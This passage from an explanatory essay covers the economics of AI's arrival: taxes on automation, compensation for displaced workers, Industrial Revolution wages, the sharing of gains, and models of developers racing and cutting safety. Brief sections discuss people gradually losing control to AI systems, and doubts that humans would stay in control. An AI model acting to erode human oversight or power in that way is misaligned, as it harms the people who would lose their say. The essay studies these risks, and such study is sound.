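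In the simplest version of the model, a tax on automation combined with programmes that influence when workers change jobs can make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off. Beraja and Zorzi then build a more detailed version, matched to American wages since 1980, in which a tax on automation is the government's only tool. They weight people's welfare so that the government has no reason to redistribute for its own sake.

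With no policy, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best tax lengthens this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5 per cent of firms' investment in automation, rises to roughly 7 per cent after a decade and reaches about zero in year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of a permanent 0.80 per cent rise in consumption. Workers in other occupations lose 0.19 per cent, and people who enter the workforce later lose 0.08 per cent, partly because firms pay lower dividends. Overall, welfare rises by 0.20 per cent.

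That is a small gain for a six-year delay, and it depends heavily on the details of the model. In an earlier version, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put the gain at about 4 per cent, twenty times as much. The published figure stays between 0.19 and 0.29 per cent under most of the alternative assumptions they try. However, they report that the gain is larger when wages in automated and other occupations diverge faster than they did after 1980. The result may therefore understate the case for slowing a technology that spreads much faster than industrial robots and office software did.

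A government that accepts this argument can act on it without a new tax. Many countries subsidise investment in equipment, and Beraja and Zorzi point out that they could temporarily reduce these subsidies, as South Korea did when it cut its tax credits for automation.

### Paying workers instead of slowing down

Both models assume that the government can't compensate displaced workers directly. Lehr and Restrepo show that if it could send money to exactly the people affected, there would be no reason to tax the technology. Firms could automate as fast as they liked and the winners could pay the losers, so speed and distribution would be separable in practice. The economist Nicholas Kaldor argued similarly in 1939 that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and compensate the people who lost.

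Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to give each displaced worker about $19,000 on average, or three and a half months' pay, to help them as much as the tax on automation does. The total would be about $1.1 trillion for the American workforce of 1980. That is 40 times the present value of funding the country's main programme for workers displaced by trade at its 2022 budget for ever. The comparison suggests that Congress has never been willing to pay for compensation on this scale, though it does not prove that such compensation is impossible.

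That programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, is the longest test of the idea. President Kennedy created it in 1962 to accompany lower tariffs, and it offered displaced workers free training and up to 75 per cent of their old wage for a year. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, describes how strict rules and official neglect kept it from helping anyone until November 1969, when officials approved the first application. By then, the workers in the opening example who faced a sudden fall in pay would have suffered half of their total loss.

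Congress loosened the rules for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then became stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in the next two years. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early and middle 2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for every dollar that workers lost to trade, payments from the programme rose by less than a cent. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

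The workers the programme did reach may have benefited a good deal, although an official evaluation published in 2012 estimated that it cost society about $54,000 more per participant than it returned. But the study followed people for only four years, during a deep recession, and the participants may have differed from the workers in the comparison group.

The economist Benjamin Hyman later found a better comparison. Some government investigators approved far more applications than others, so similar workers could get different decisions depending on who handled their case. Workers who retrained through the programme gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they studied, but earned $50,000 more over ten years. Hyman and two colleagues also studied a scheme that paid workers over 50 part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. It raised their earnings by $18,000 over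 four years, and they concluded that it returned more to the government than it cost.

The programme therefore failed mainly because it didn't reach enough people, which a better design might fix. Leibenluft recommends generous help for everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, with extra support for the people a particular shock hits hardest. Officials then wouldn't have to decide whether AI caused each layoff. Lehr and Restrepo object that broad programmes are poorly targeted, because most of the people who work less in response to them were never displaced. Their objection concerns shocks that hit a minority of workers, and it would be much weaker if AI displaced a large part of the workforce.

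Compensation could also affect how quickly a technology is adopted. Leibenluft cites research showing that counties where more applications succeeded were less likely to ask for tariffs against imports. If people who lose from a technology react the same way, supporters of rapid adoption have a practical reason to pay them early. But Leibenluft also notes that politicians used the programme as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the job losses. A promise of compensation can therefore remove the pressure to slow down even if workers never receive the money.

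### Early evidence from AI

So far, AI doesn't seem to have caused mass unemployment in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examine payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026 and find no sign of widespread job losses. However, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. This gap has grown steadily since they first reported it in August 2025, and they find nothing similar among experienced workers.

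The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. The gap would be 19 per cent if, for example, employment fell by 11 per cent in the exposed occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the others.

The cause is also in dispute. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google attributed the original finding to interest rates, although the original researchers had tried to control for other economic shocks. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers exposed to AI in both the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. This makes an error in one set of payroll data a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out interest rates, which rose sharply in both countries that year. The gap grew steadily and didn't appear among older workers in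 the same occupations, which fits the AI explanation better, but firms cutting costs for any reason often start by hiring fewer beginners.

If AI is the cause, neither model describes these losses. In both, the people who need protection are established workers stuck in a declining occupation. New workers can start wherever they like, which is why Beraja and Zorzi's tax makes later generations slightly worse off. With AI, established workers seem to have kept their jobs while newcomers have had trouble getting in.

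A slower transition could still help young people, because they also need time to adjust. Someone who finished a four-year degree in 2026 chose it in about 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. If firms had adopted AI over fifteen years instead of four, more students could have seen the change coming and studied something else. But a tax on automation that raised wages in exposed occupations would also encourage some students to keep training for jobs that were about to disappear. And more time to choose only helps if other occupations still have jobs for them. This is an assumption in both models, and advanced AI might make it false.

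## Who receives the gains and whether they can be shared afterwards

Compensation for displaced workers has to come out of somebody's gains, so it matters who receives those gains. The best argument for treating speed separately from who benefits is that most people get a share without anyone arranging it. Rivals copy an invention, its price falls, and the inventor keeps only a small part of its value. A government can tax that part, along with the other income that growth creates, and pay the people who missed out. On this view, faster development helps nearly everyone sooner, and the tax system can deal with any unfairness that remains.

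### How much innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated the inventor's part in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits above a normal return that a firm earns because it has innovated. Suppose an innovation permanently lowers the cost of making something. The innovator at first keeps a share α of the saving as extra profit, and buyers get the rest through lower prices. As rivals catch up, the extra profit shrinks at a rate λ each year. In a simplified version of the calculation, with a discount rate of r, the innovator ends up with

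α × r/(r + λ)

of the total value of the saving.

Nordhaus used American data for 1948 to 2001 to compare productivity growth with prices and profits. If innovators had kept most of the savings from their innovations, profits would have jumped whenever productivity did. He found only a weak effect and put α at about 7 per cent. He judged that the extra profits shrank by about 20 per cent a year, and concluded that innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the value they created. The simplified formula gives this result at a discount rate of about 9 per cent. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators captured a tiny fraction of the value.

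Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) rounds the figure to 2 per cent and says the other 98 per cent flows to society. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". He believes that technology raises wages, and he opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, because he thinks it would make people dependent on the state. He says markets create the wealth that pays for social welfare, but he relies mainly on prices and wages to spread the gains.

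Nordhaus's figure is good evidence that inventors don't usually keep most of the benefit. But it's an average over half a century, and a particular technology could be very different. If the owner of an AI system could keep half of the initial saving, and rivals eroded that profit by only 5 per cent a year, the same formula would give the owner 32 per cent. The result depends on how easily competitors can catch up.

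The gains can be very unequal even if the company behind an invention keeps only 2 per cent of them. Suppose an invention is worth $1 trillion to a country of 300 million people, and 1,000 shareholders own the company that made it. With a 2 per cent share, the shareholders get $20 million each, and everyone else gets an average of about $3,300. Nordhaus's estimate doesn't show who gets the other 98 per cent. People who can't afford the product may get nothing, and people who lose their jobs to it may be worse off even after prices fall.

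Andreessen argues that technology raises wages because it raises productivity and a market pays workers according to their marginal productivity, the extra output from hiring one more of them. But technology can raise average productivity without raising marginal productivity. Suppose ten people in a warehouse move 1,000 boxes a day, and new machines let one person move 2,000. Output per worker rises from 100 boxes to 2,000, but a second worker might add nothing. Wages rise only if the warehouse or another employer has useful work for that worker.

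### Engels' pause

Industrial Britain is the best-known case in which wages fell behind output. Allen (2009) called the episode "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Workers did eventually share in the growth, but someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 55 by 1840, when wages began to catch up.

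Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New machines made each worker more productive, which had the same effect on the economy as adding workers. This larger effective workforce needed equipment, housing and roads, and employers could do little to replace capital with labour. Allen estimates that a 10 per cent change in the cost of labour relative to capital changed the ratio of capital to labour by only about 2 per cent. Capital therefore became scarce, and its rate of return rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth.

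Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so investment rose as profits grew, from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. By about the middle of the nineteenth century, the supply of capital had caught up with what the new technology required, and wages began to rise with productivity.

If Allen is right, growth couldn't be separated from distribution in practice. In his model, moving £100 from capitalists to workers would have cut investment by about £20, which would have slowed the growth that later raised wages. A tax could have avoided this drop in investment if the government had invested the money on the workers' behalf, but Allen doesn't model that policy.

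However, his results don't show that slower invention would have helped workers. When he simulates the economy with productivity growing at its pre-industrial rate, inequality doesn't rise, but the economy doesn't grow either. When he keeps the faster technology and removes population growth, the pause in wage growth largely disappears, because the country no longer has to equip so many new workers. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) also attributes the stagnation of wages to rapid population growth.

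### How long was the pause?

Historians disagree about how far wages fell behind. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) reworks Allen's calculation and finds that output per worker rose by 39 per cent, not 46, between 1780 and 1840. He notes that the 12 per cent rise in wages comes from Charles Feinstein's index, and that Allen's own version of the index gives 18 per cent. Other estimates he reports are much higher.

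| Estimate | Rise in workers' real earnings, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Most or all of the gap disappears with the figures in the bottom two rows. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) gets a higher figure because it uses the pay of people hired by the year. Most earlier estimates multiply a daily wage by about 250 days, but people may have worked more than 300 days a year during the Industrial Revolution. If so, those estimates understate what workers earned, and part of the increase in earnings came from working more days. Someone who goes from 250 days to 300 at the same daily wage earns 20 per cent more.

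Allen replies that Clark's index also shows a pause, though a milder one. Crafts keeps Allen's earnings figures because he sees no good reason to prefer the higher ones, but he disputes that capitalists gained at the expense of workers. He distinguishes what a wage can buy from what it costs an employer. Suppose a weaver's pay and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves. The weaver can buy no more bread, but his employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay him.

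Crafts finds that wages measured against the price of what Britain produced roughly kept up with output per worker over the longer run. Labour's share of national income rose from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44 per cent. The profit share rose from 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, mainly because the landlords' share fell. British export prices also fell sharply relative to import prices, so some of the gains from the new machines probably went to people abroad who bought cheap cotton. That fits Nordhaus's finding that buyers receive most of the benefit, though the buyers weren't always the people whose work the machines had changed.

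The average also doesn't show what happened in particular trades. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that cotton textiles became one of Britain's largest industries, yet cotton weavers' real wages didn't rise for decades. The economist David Ricardo first expected machinery to help workers but later changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles.

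People now use this history in arguments about AI. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from the Washington policy institute ITIF, calls the story of stagnant wages contested at best and possibly wrong, and criticises activists for using it to argue for slowing AI. The story is contested, but if Crafts is right, it's a poor precedent for either side. He finds that labour productivity grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year in the 60 years after 1770, so we can't use Britain to show what happens when a technology replaces labour quickly. The later rise in wages is equally weak evidence that workers would recover from such a change.

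Crafts's figures suggest that British workers would have been worse off without the new technology. The population was growing so fast that, based on earlier patterns, he would have expected real wages to fall by about 25 per cent by 1820. Instead, they rose by about 12 per cent.

### Arrival and use in poor countries

The gains from a technology also have to reach other countries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, spread over the past two centuries. They measured separately how long a technology took to arrive in a country and how widely people there eventually used it.

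Early textile machinery and steamships took more than a century to reach the average country, while the internet took less than ten years. Poor countries used to wait far longer than rich ones for new technologies, and that difference shrank. But the difference in how intensively people in rich and poor countries used a technology once it arrived grew. Comin and Mestieri estimate that these two patterns together account for about 80 per cent of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

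Suppose a technology is worth $1,000 a year to each person who uses it. If it arrives in a country today but only one person in five ever uses it, the average benefit per person over 30 years is $6,000. If it arrives ten years late and everyone uses it, the average over the same 30 years is $20,000. So the date of arrival can matter much less than what limits use, such as low incomes, poor electricity supplies or a lack of trained people.

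This weakens the claim that speed benefits everyone, but it isn't a reason to slow development, because in the example an earlier arrival still helps the fifth of the population who use the technology. Comin and Mestieri also average across many technologies and rely on a model to infer how use affects income. Low use may be a result of poverty as well as a cause.

### Antiretroviral drugs

Drugs for HIV show what it can take to share a technology after it exists. In 1996, doctors found that a combination of antiretroviral drugs could keep the virus under control. The death rate from HIV in the United States fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. But a year's treatment cost more than $10,000, and most people with HIV lived in sub-Saharan Africa. By 2002, only around 50,000 of the about four million people there who needed the drugs were taking them. AIDS was killing more than a million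 people a year in the region.

The drugs were expensive mainly because of patents. Indian law at the time let companies patent a way of making a medicine but not the medicine itself, so Indian manufacturers could copy drugs patented elsewhere. In February 2001, one of them, Cipla, offered the combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year per patient. Two months later, under pressure from activists, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that made cheaper medicines easier to obtain. In November, the members of the World Trade Organization agreed that patent rules shouldn't stop governments from protecting public health.

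Low prices weren't enough, since many patients couldn't afford even $350 and many clinics couldn't provide the treatment. Donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and the United States began its own programme, PEPFAR, the following year. More than 800,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking the drugs by the end of 2005, and more than seven million by 2012.

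Governments could also prolong the delay. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government resisted providing antiretroviral drugs. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) estimates that this resistance led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

So it was possible to share the gains afterwards on a large scale, but this took about eight years to get properly started, and nobody could compensate the people who died in the meantime. It also depended on conditions that other technologies may not meet: the drugs were cheap to make, a capable manufacturer was legally free to copy them, and rich countries were willing to pay. If a company keeps an AI system on its own computers, other companies don't have a product they can copy, as they did with the drugs.

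An earlier agreement about access to the drugs would have saved more lives. Developing them more slowly would have led to more deaths in rich countries and probably wouldn't have brought treatment to Africa any sooner. It might even have delayed treatment there further, because India began granting patents on medicines themselves in 2005. If the combination had appeared ten years later, Indian companies might not have been able to sell copies.

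### Steering innovation

Governments could also try to change what kind of technology people invent, so that less sharing is needed later. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages when it comes with new tasks that make workers more valuable, or when other parts of the economy hire enough people. A summary of their paper by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative applies this to AI. An AI system that helps a nurse make diagnoses she couldn't make before gives her a new task, while one that replaces her doesn't. Acemoglu and Johnson add that even when technology is helpful, workers are unlikely to share in the gains from higher productivity unless they have the power to demand it.

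In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask when it's worth giving up some output for a technology that is better for workers. Their answer depends on how well a government can redistribute income. Suppose a country has to choose between two inventions, with gains and losses in billions of dollars.

| | Owners | Workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention that replaces workers | +14 | −4 | +10 |
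| Invention that assists workers | +4 | +4 | +8 |

If the government can transfer money without loss, it should choose the first invention and move $8 billion from owners to workers. Workers then gain $4 billion, as they would from the second invention, and owners gain $6 billion instead of $4 billion. But if tax avoidance, administration and weaker incentives use up half of every dollar transferred, giving workers the same gain would cost owners $16 billion, more than the $14 billion they made from the first invention. Owners would then be better off with the second invention, and workers would gain the same amount.

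Steering is therefore most useful where taxes and benefits work badly. Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology makes labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more important, but then becomes less important once keeping people in work costs too much. At that point, the government should rely more on redistribution.

Like differential technological development, steering needn't slow research overall. AI may be harder to steer than most technologies because the same general-purpose model can advise a nurse this year and do much of her job the next, and a regulator may not be able to predict which use will become more common. Taxes and subsidies could still influence how firms use such a model. Many tax systems, for example, charge firms more for employing a person than for buying a machine.

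### Promising a share in advance

But if nobody manages to steer AI and it makes a few companies extremely rich, the case for growing first and sharing later rests on Bostrom and colleagues' point that a rich enough world could support everyone with a small share of its output.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and three colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become extremely large compared with the world economy. In an illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If the world economy produced $100 trillion a year, a company with profits of $2 trillion would give away $209 billion.

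The promise is cheap to make today because any one company is unlikely to earn such profits. A company that had already earned them would have much more to lose by signing. The proposal therefore allows companies to share the profits later but requires them to commit early.

Whether the promise would hold is less certain. A company with profits that large might be able to influence the courts, move to another country, or keep its reported profits low by investing what it earned. OpenAI set up an arrangement with a similar purpose in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In 2025, before any windfall had arrived, OpenAI replaced the limits with ordinary shares and left the non-profit with about a quarter of the company, a stake that may be worth a great deal.

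Governments could also use taxes to share the gains. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, worries that AI could leave the economy stuck with extremely fast growth and extreme inequality. He proposes wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone who loses their job has to take a lower-paid one, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If demand for labour falls permanently, he expects a large part of the workforce to need long-term income support, paid for by taxes on the companies that benefit or higher taxes on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments of their own.

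Amodei expects fast growth to provide the tax revenue for all this. He still treats speed as relevant to sharing, because some of his measures are meant to slow job losses and give society time to adjust. His income support would also be national. A garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to an American company's robots would have no vote on American taxes. For people in poorer countries, Amodei suggests trade and regulatory policies that spread the benefits of AI, such as common rules for approving new drugs, but he doesn't propose income support.

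### Capital when labour is no longer scarce

Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the growth model discussed earlier, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that taxes would have to go much further. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth tends to concentrate because the return on capital exceeds the rate of economic growth. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed labour. A weaver with one loom may be able to run a second, but a tenth is useless without somebody to run it. As owners accumulate looms, each new one earns less and weavers can ask for higher pay.

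If machines can run the looms, and can also build and repair them, new capital keeps its value without more workers. Wages then shrink as a share of income, and people's incomes depend on what they own. Rich families can save more of their returns, so the gap between them and everyone else keeps growing. Suppose two families earn 5 per cent a year on their wealth. One starts with $1 million and spends all its returns, while the other starts with $100 million and spends a fifth of its returns. After 50 years, the first family still has $1 million and the second has about $711 million.

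Trammell and Patel conclude that most wealth would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, unless governments imposed steeply progressive taxes on capital. The taxes would need to be international, because owners could otherwise move their capital to wherever taxes were lowest.

Some critics doubt that labour would lose its value. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues in *AI and the Human Condition* that people will keep wanting things made or done by other people, and that this demand will create new jobs. People still pay to watch human chess players, even though computers play better. But such jobs would have to employ billions of people, not just a few stars. The money to pay them would also still come largely from the machines' owners.

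Another possible reply is that land, energy and minerals would remain scarce, so capital would again earn less as more of it accumulated. That would change who was rich but wouldn't necessarily help people who owned nothing, because landlords, like robot owners, don't need employees. A better reply is that inequality matters less if everyone is well off, but a government would still have to guarantee that everyone was.

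Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel assume too much. He doubts that people would remain in control, or that today's property rights would survive, if AI systems did all the work and made most of the decisions. If he is right, shareholders might be no more secure than workers.

If property rights survive, it matters whether people receive their part of the gains early, as property, or later, through taxes. At a return of 10 per cent a year, $1,000 of shares given to each person today would be worth about $17,400 in 30 years. If all capital grew at that rate, a government that waited and gave everyone $17,400 then would need the same fraction of total capital, so sharing would be no less affordable. But it would have to take the money from people who had owned it for 30 years and might be powerful enough to refuse, whereas shares given out today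 would already belong to the recipients.

### Whether people could still claim a share

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) develops this worry, arguing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore force a change of policy by striking or refusing to fight, and even when they don't, leaders have a reason to keep them educated and healthy. If AI systems take over these roles one at a time, that reason weakens, even if nobody seizes power and no AI system rebels.

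Losing influence in one area can also make it harder for people to resist losing it in another. Voters might struggle to raise taxes on AI companies if those companies paid for most political campaigns and provided the systems that write the news. A government that depended on the companies' taxes might also hesitate to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, where the government has less need to tax its citizens and less reason to listen to them.

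Oil states have differed widely in how they share their wealth. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil in its waters in 1969. It taxed the profits heavily and later put the money into a public fund that now owns shares worldwide. In many countries that had weaker governments when oil was found, a small elite took most of the proceeds. The comparison suggests that people can share wealth that doesn't depend on their labour if they have strong institutions before it arrives. It is an imperfect guide to AI, because Norway still needed its people to work, pay taxes and run the state.

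Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, with no requirement to work. The payment is popular, but in 2016, when oil revenue had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of it. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so, and the size of the dividend now depends on what politicians decide each year.

Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet they receive a large part of public spending in most rich countries, so votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But younger voters support pensions partly because they expect to grow old and their parents already have. The owners of AI companies wouldn't expect to become unemployed office workers. Votes also protect people only if officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and AI could remove that safeguard if it took over their jobs.

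AI might also help people defend their interests. Amodei proposes giving anyone who faces legal or regulatory action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He also wants checks on both companies and governments, including a requirement that autonomous weapons answer to courts and legislatures instead of blindly following orders. If reforms like these worked, people could keep much of their influence without being needed as workers. But the reforms would have to take effect while legislators still had reason to listen to ordinary voters, and Amodei complains that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may take to act.

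So speed matters for a reason that doesn't depend on wages or prices. The workers who waited seven years for Trade Adjustment Assistance still had votes, and most could find other jobs. If AI replaced most workers within seven years, and a programme to compensate them took equally long to start, they might by then have much less power to insist on being paid.

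## How competition for the gains sets the speed

How developers expect to divide the gains can affect how fast they go. If the first company to build a powerful AI system will make a fortune and the second will go bankrupt, both have a reason to hurry, even if both would rather take longer and test more. If they would earn about the same regardless of who finished first, they would gain little by finishing a month earlier.

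Several models treat competition for the gains as a race in which going faster means accepting more danger, and a disaster hurts every competitor, whoever caused it. These models can show which features of the prize make people hurry, but not how dangerous a real race is, because their numbers are invented or assumed.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

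A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Enmity can exist without dislike. A team that only wants money has an enmity of 1 if the loser gets nothing, and 0.5 if the loser gets half as much as the winner.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 per cent. The value of winning exceeds that of losing by the enmity, e, multiplied by the safety level, so at an enmity of 1 and a safety level of 0.8, the cut brings an expected gain of 0.008. The expected loss is 0.005, because the team accepts one more percentage point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway.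 Both teams therefore keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5, the gain never exceeds the loss, so neither team cuts safety.

A planner in charge of both teams would always choose full safety, since the model has no penalty for delay and one of the teams will win anyway. The teams would prefer that too. At an enmity of 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25 from the race and 0.5 if both choose full safety.

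Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the same two teams show that the danger also depends on what the teams know about each other.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity of 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it has little skill takes more risk because it has no other way to win. When both teams know everything, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. If it leads by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it will choose a safety level of 0.3. At any higher level, the other team could overtake it and still have some chance of success. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a level of 0.6. The other team would have to drop to 0.3 to catch up, and it already expects a payoff of 0.3 from the leader's success, so it would gain nothing.

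Sharing information about progress can therefore make a race more dangerous, although rivals may need that information to trust each other. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. They also suggest favouring research in which cutting corners saves little time.

### More competitors, and racing at a loss

When enmity is 1 and teams have no information about skill, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make a race more dangerous. It studies firms trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety.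 When more firms split the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed.

Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

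An invented example shows how this can happen. AGI is worth 50 to the firm that builds it, and each of two firms loses 100 in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent if one firm races and 40 per cent if both do. The table gives one firm's expected payoff.

| | The other firm races | The other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −25 | +5 |
| Stay out | −30 | 0 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and expect to lose 25, although they would have lost nothing if both had stayed out. A planner who added up their payoffs would stop them both.

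Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that mergers, a cautious public project or a credible promise by one firm to go carefully can make the race safer. In their model, rivals respond to such a promise by slowing down too. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. This reduces the danger when there are few firms, because they also spend more on safety, but increases it when there are many.

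The advice to reduce the number of firms depends partly on the model. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that two competitors are enough to create the danger, that additional competitors make everyone less reckless, and that the most reckless competitor determines how much risk all of them take. If that last finding is right, a merger between two careful companies could leave the race just as dangerous.

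### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how many months competition might cut from the development of frontier AI. (Gan is a different economist from Gans, who modelled learning by using a technology.) The model starts when AI can automate the engineering of new AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs reserves 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its systems more capable and serving customers.

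A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. Otherwise, one winner gets half of the industry's value, and the three labs divide the other half equally. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
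|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race for half as large a prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Arriving early doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same speed for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rule in the last row is the one that maximises the labs' total payoff. To explain the difference, Gan asks how much danger another month of delay must remove to be worthwhile. For the labs as a group, it has to lower the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for a month's discounting. A racing lab requires

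N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The prize's share of the industry's value is π, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, a κ of 7.5 per cent and a prize share of one half, this comes to about 8.3 percentage points. Of these, 0.75 come from discounting and from ignoring the danger to the other two labs, and the other 7.5 come from the prize.

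The racing figures in the table's top row are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that racing labs choose to spend half their computing power on capability. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 per cent, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent, but the prize accounts for 44 per cent of the difference instead of 65, averaged over two ways of calculating its share. If the racing labs would take less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes them choose that split, and the explanation no longer fits.

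The common rule also leaves out everyone but the labs. Counting the billions of other people a catastrophe could kill would favour going even slower, though counting those who would die of ordinary diseases during the wait, as Bostrom does, would favour going faster.

One lab can't achieve much on its own here. If it slows to the speed set by the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50 per cent to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three labs.

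Making every lab spend more on safety also has a limited effect, because labs respond by going faster. If the share of spending that goes to safety rises from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs put all the rest into capability, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 not to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

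If every lab immediately published every finding about capability, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would increase the danger from all of them equally. The labs would therefore slow to the speed set by the common rule. In practice, labs would probably publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever they released.

### When fear of disaster doesn't slow anyone down

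In Gan's model, labs race less hard when they think a long delay would remove more danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race to deploy AGI, the size of the possible disaster may have no effect.

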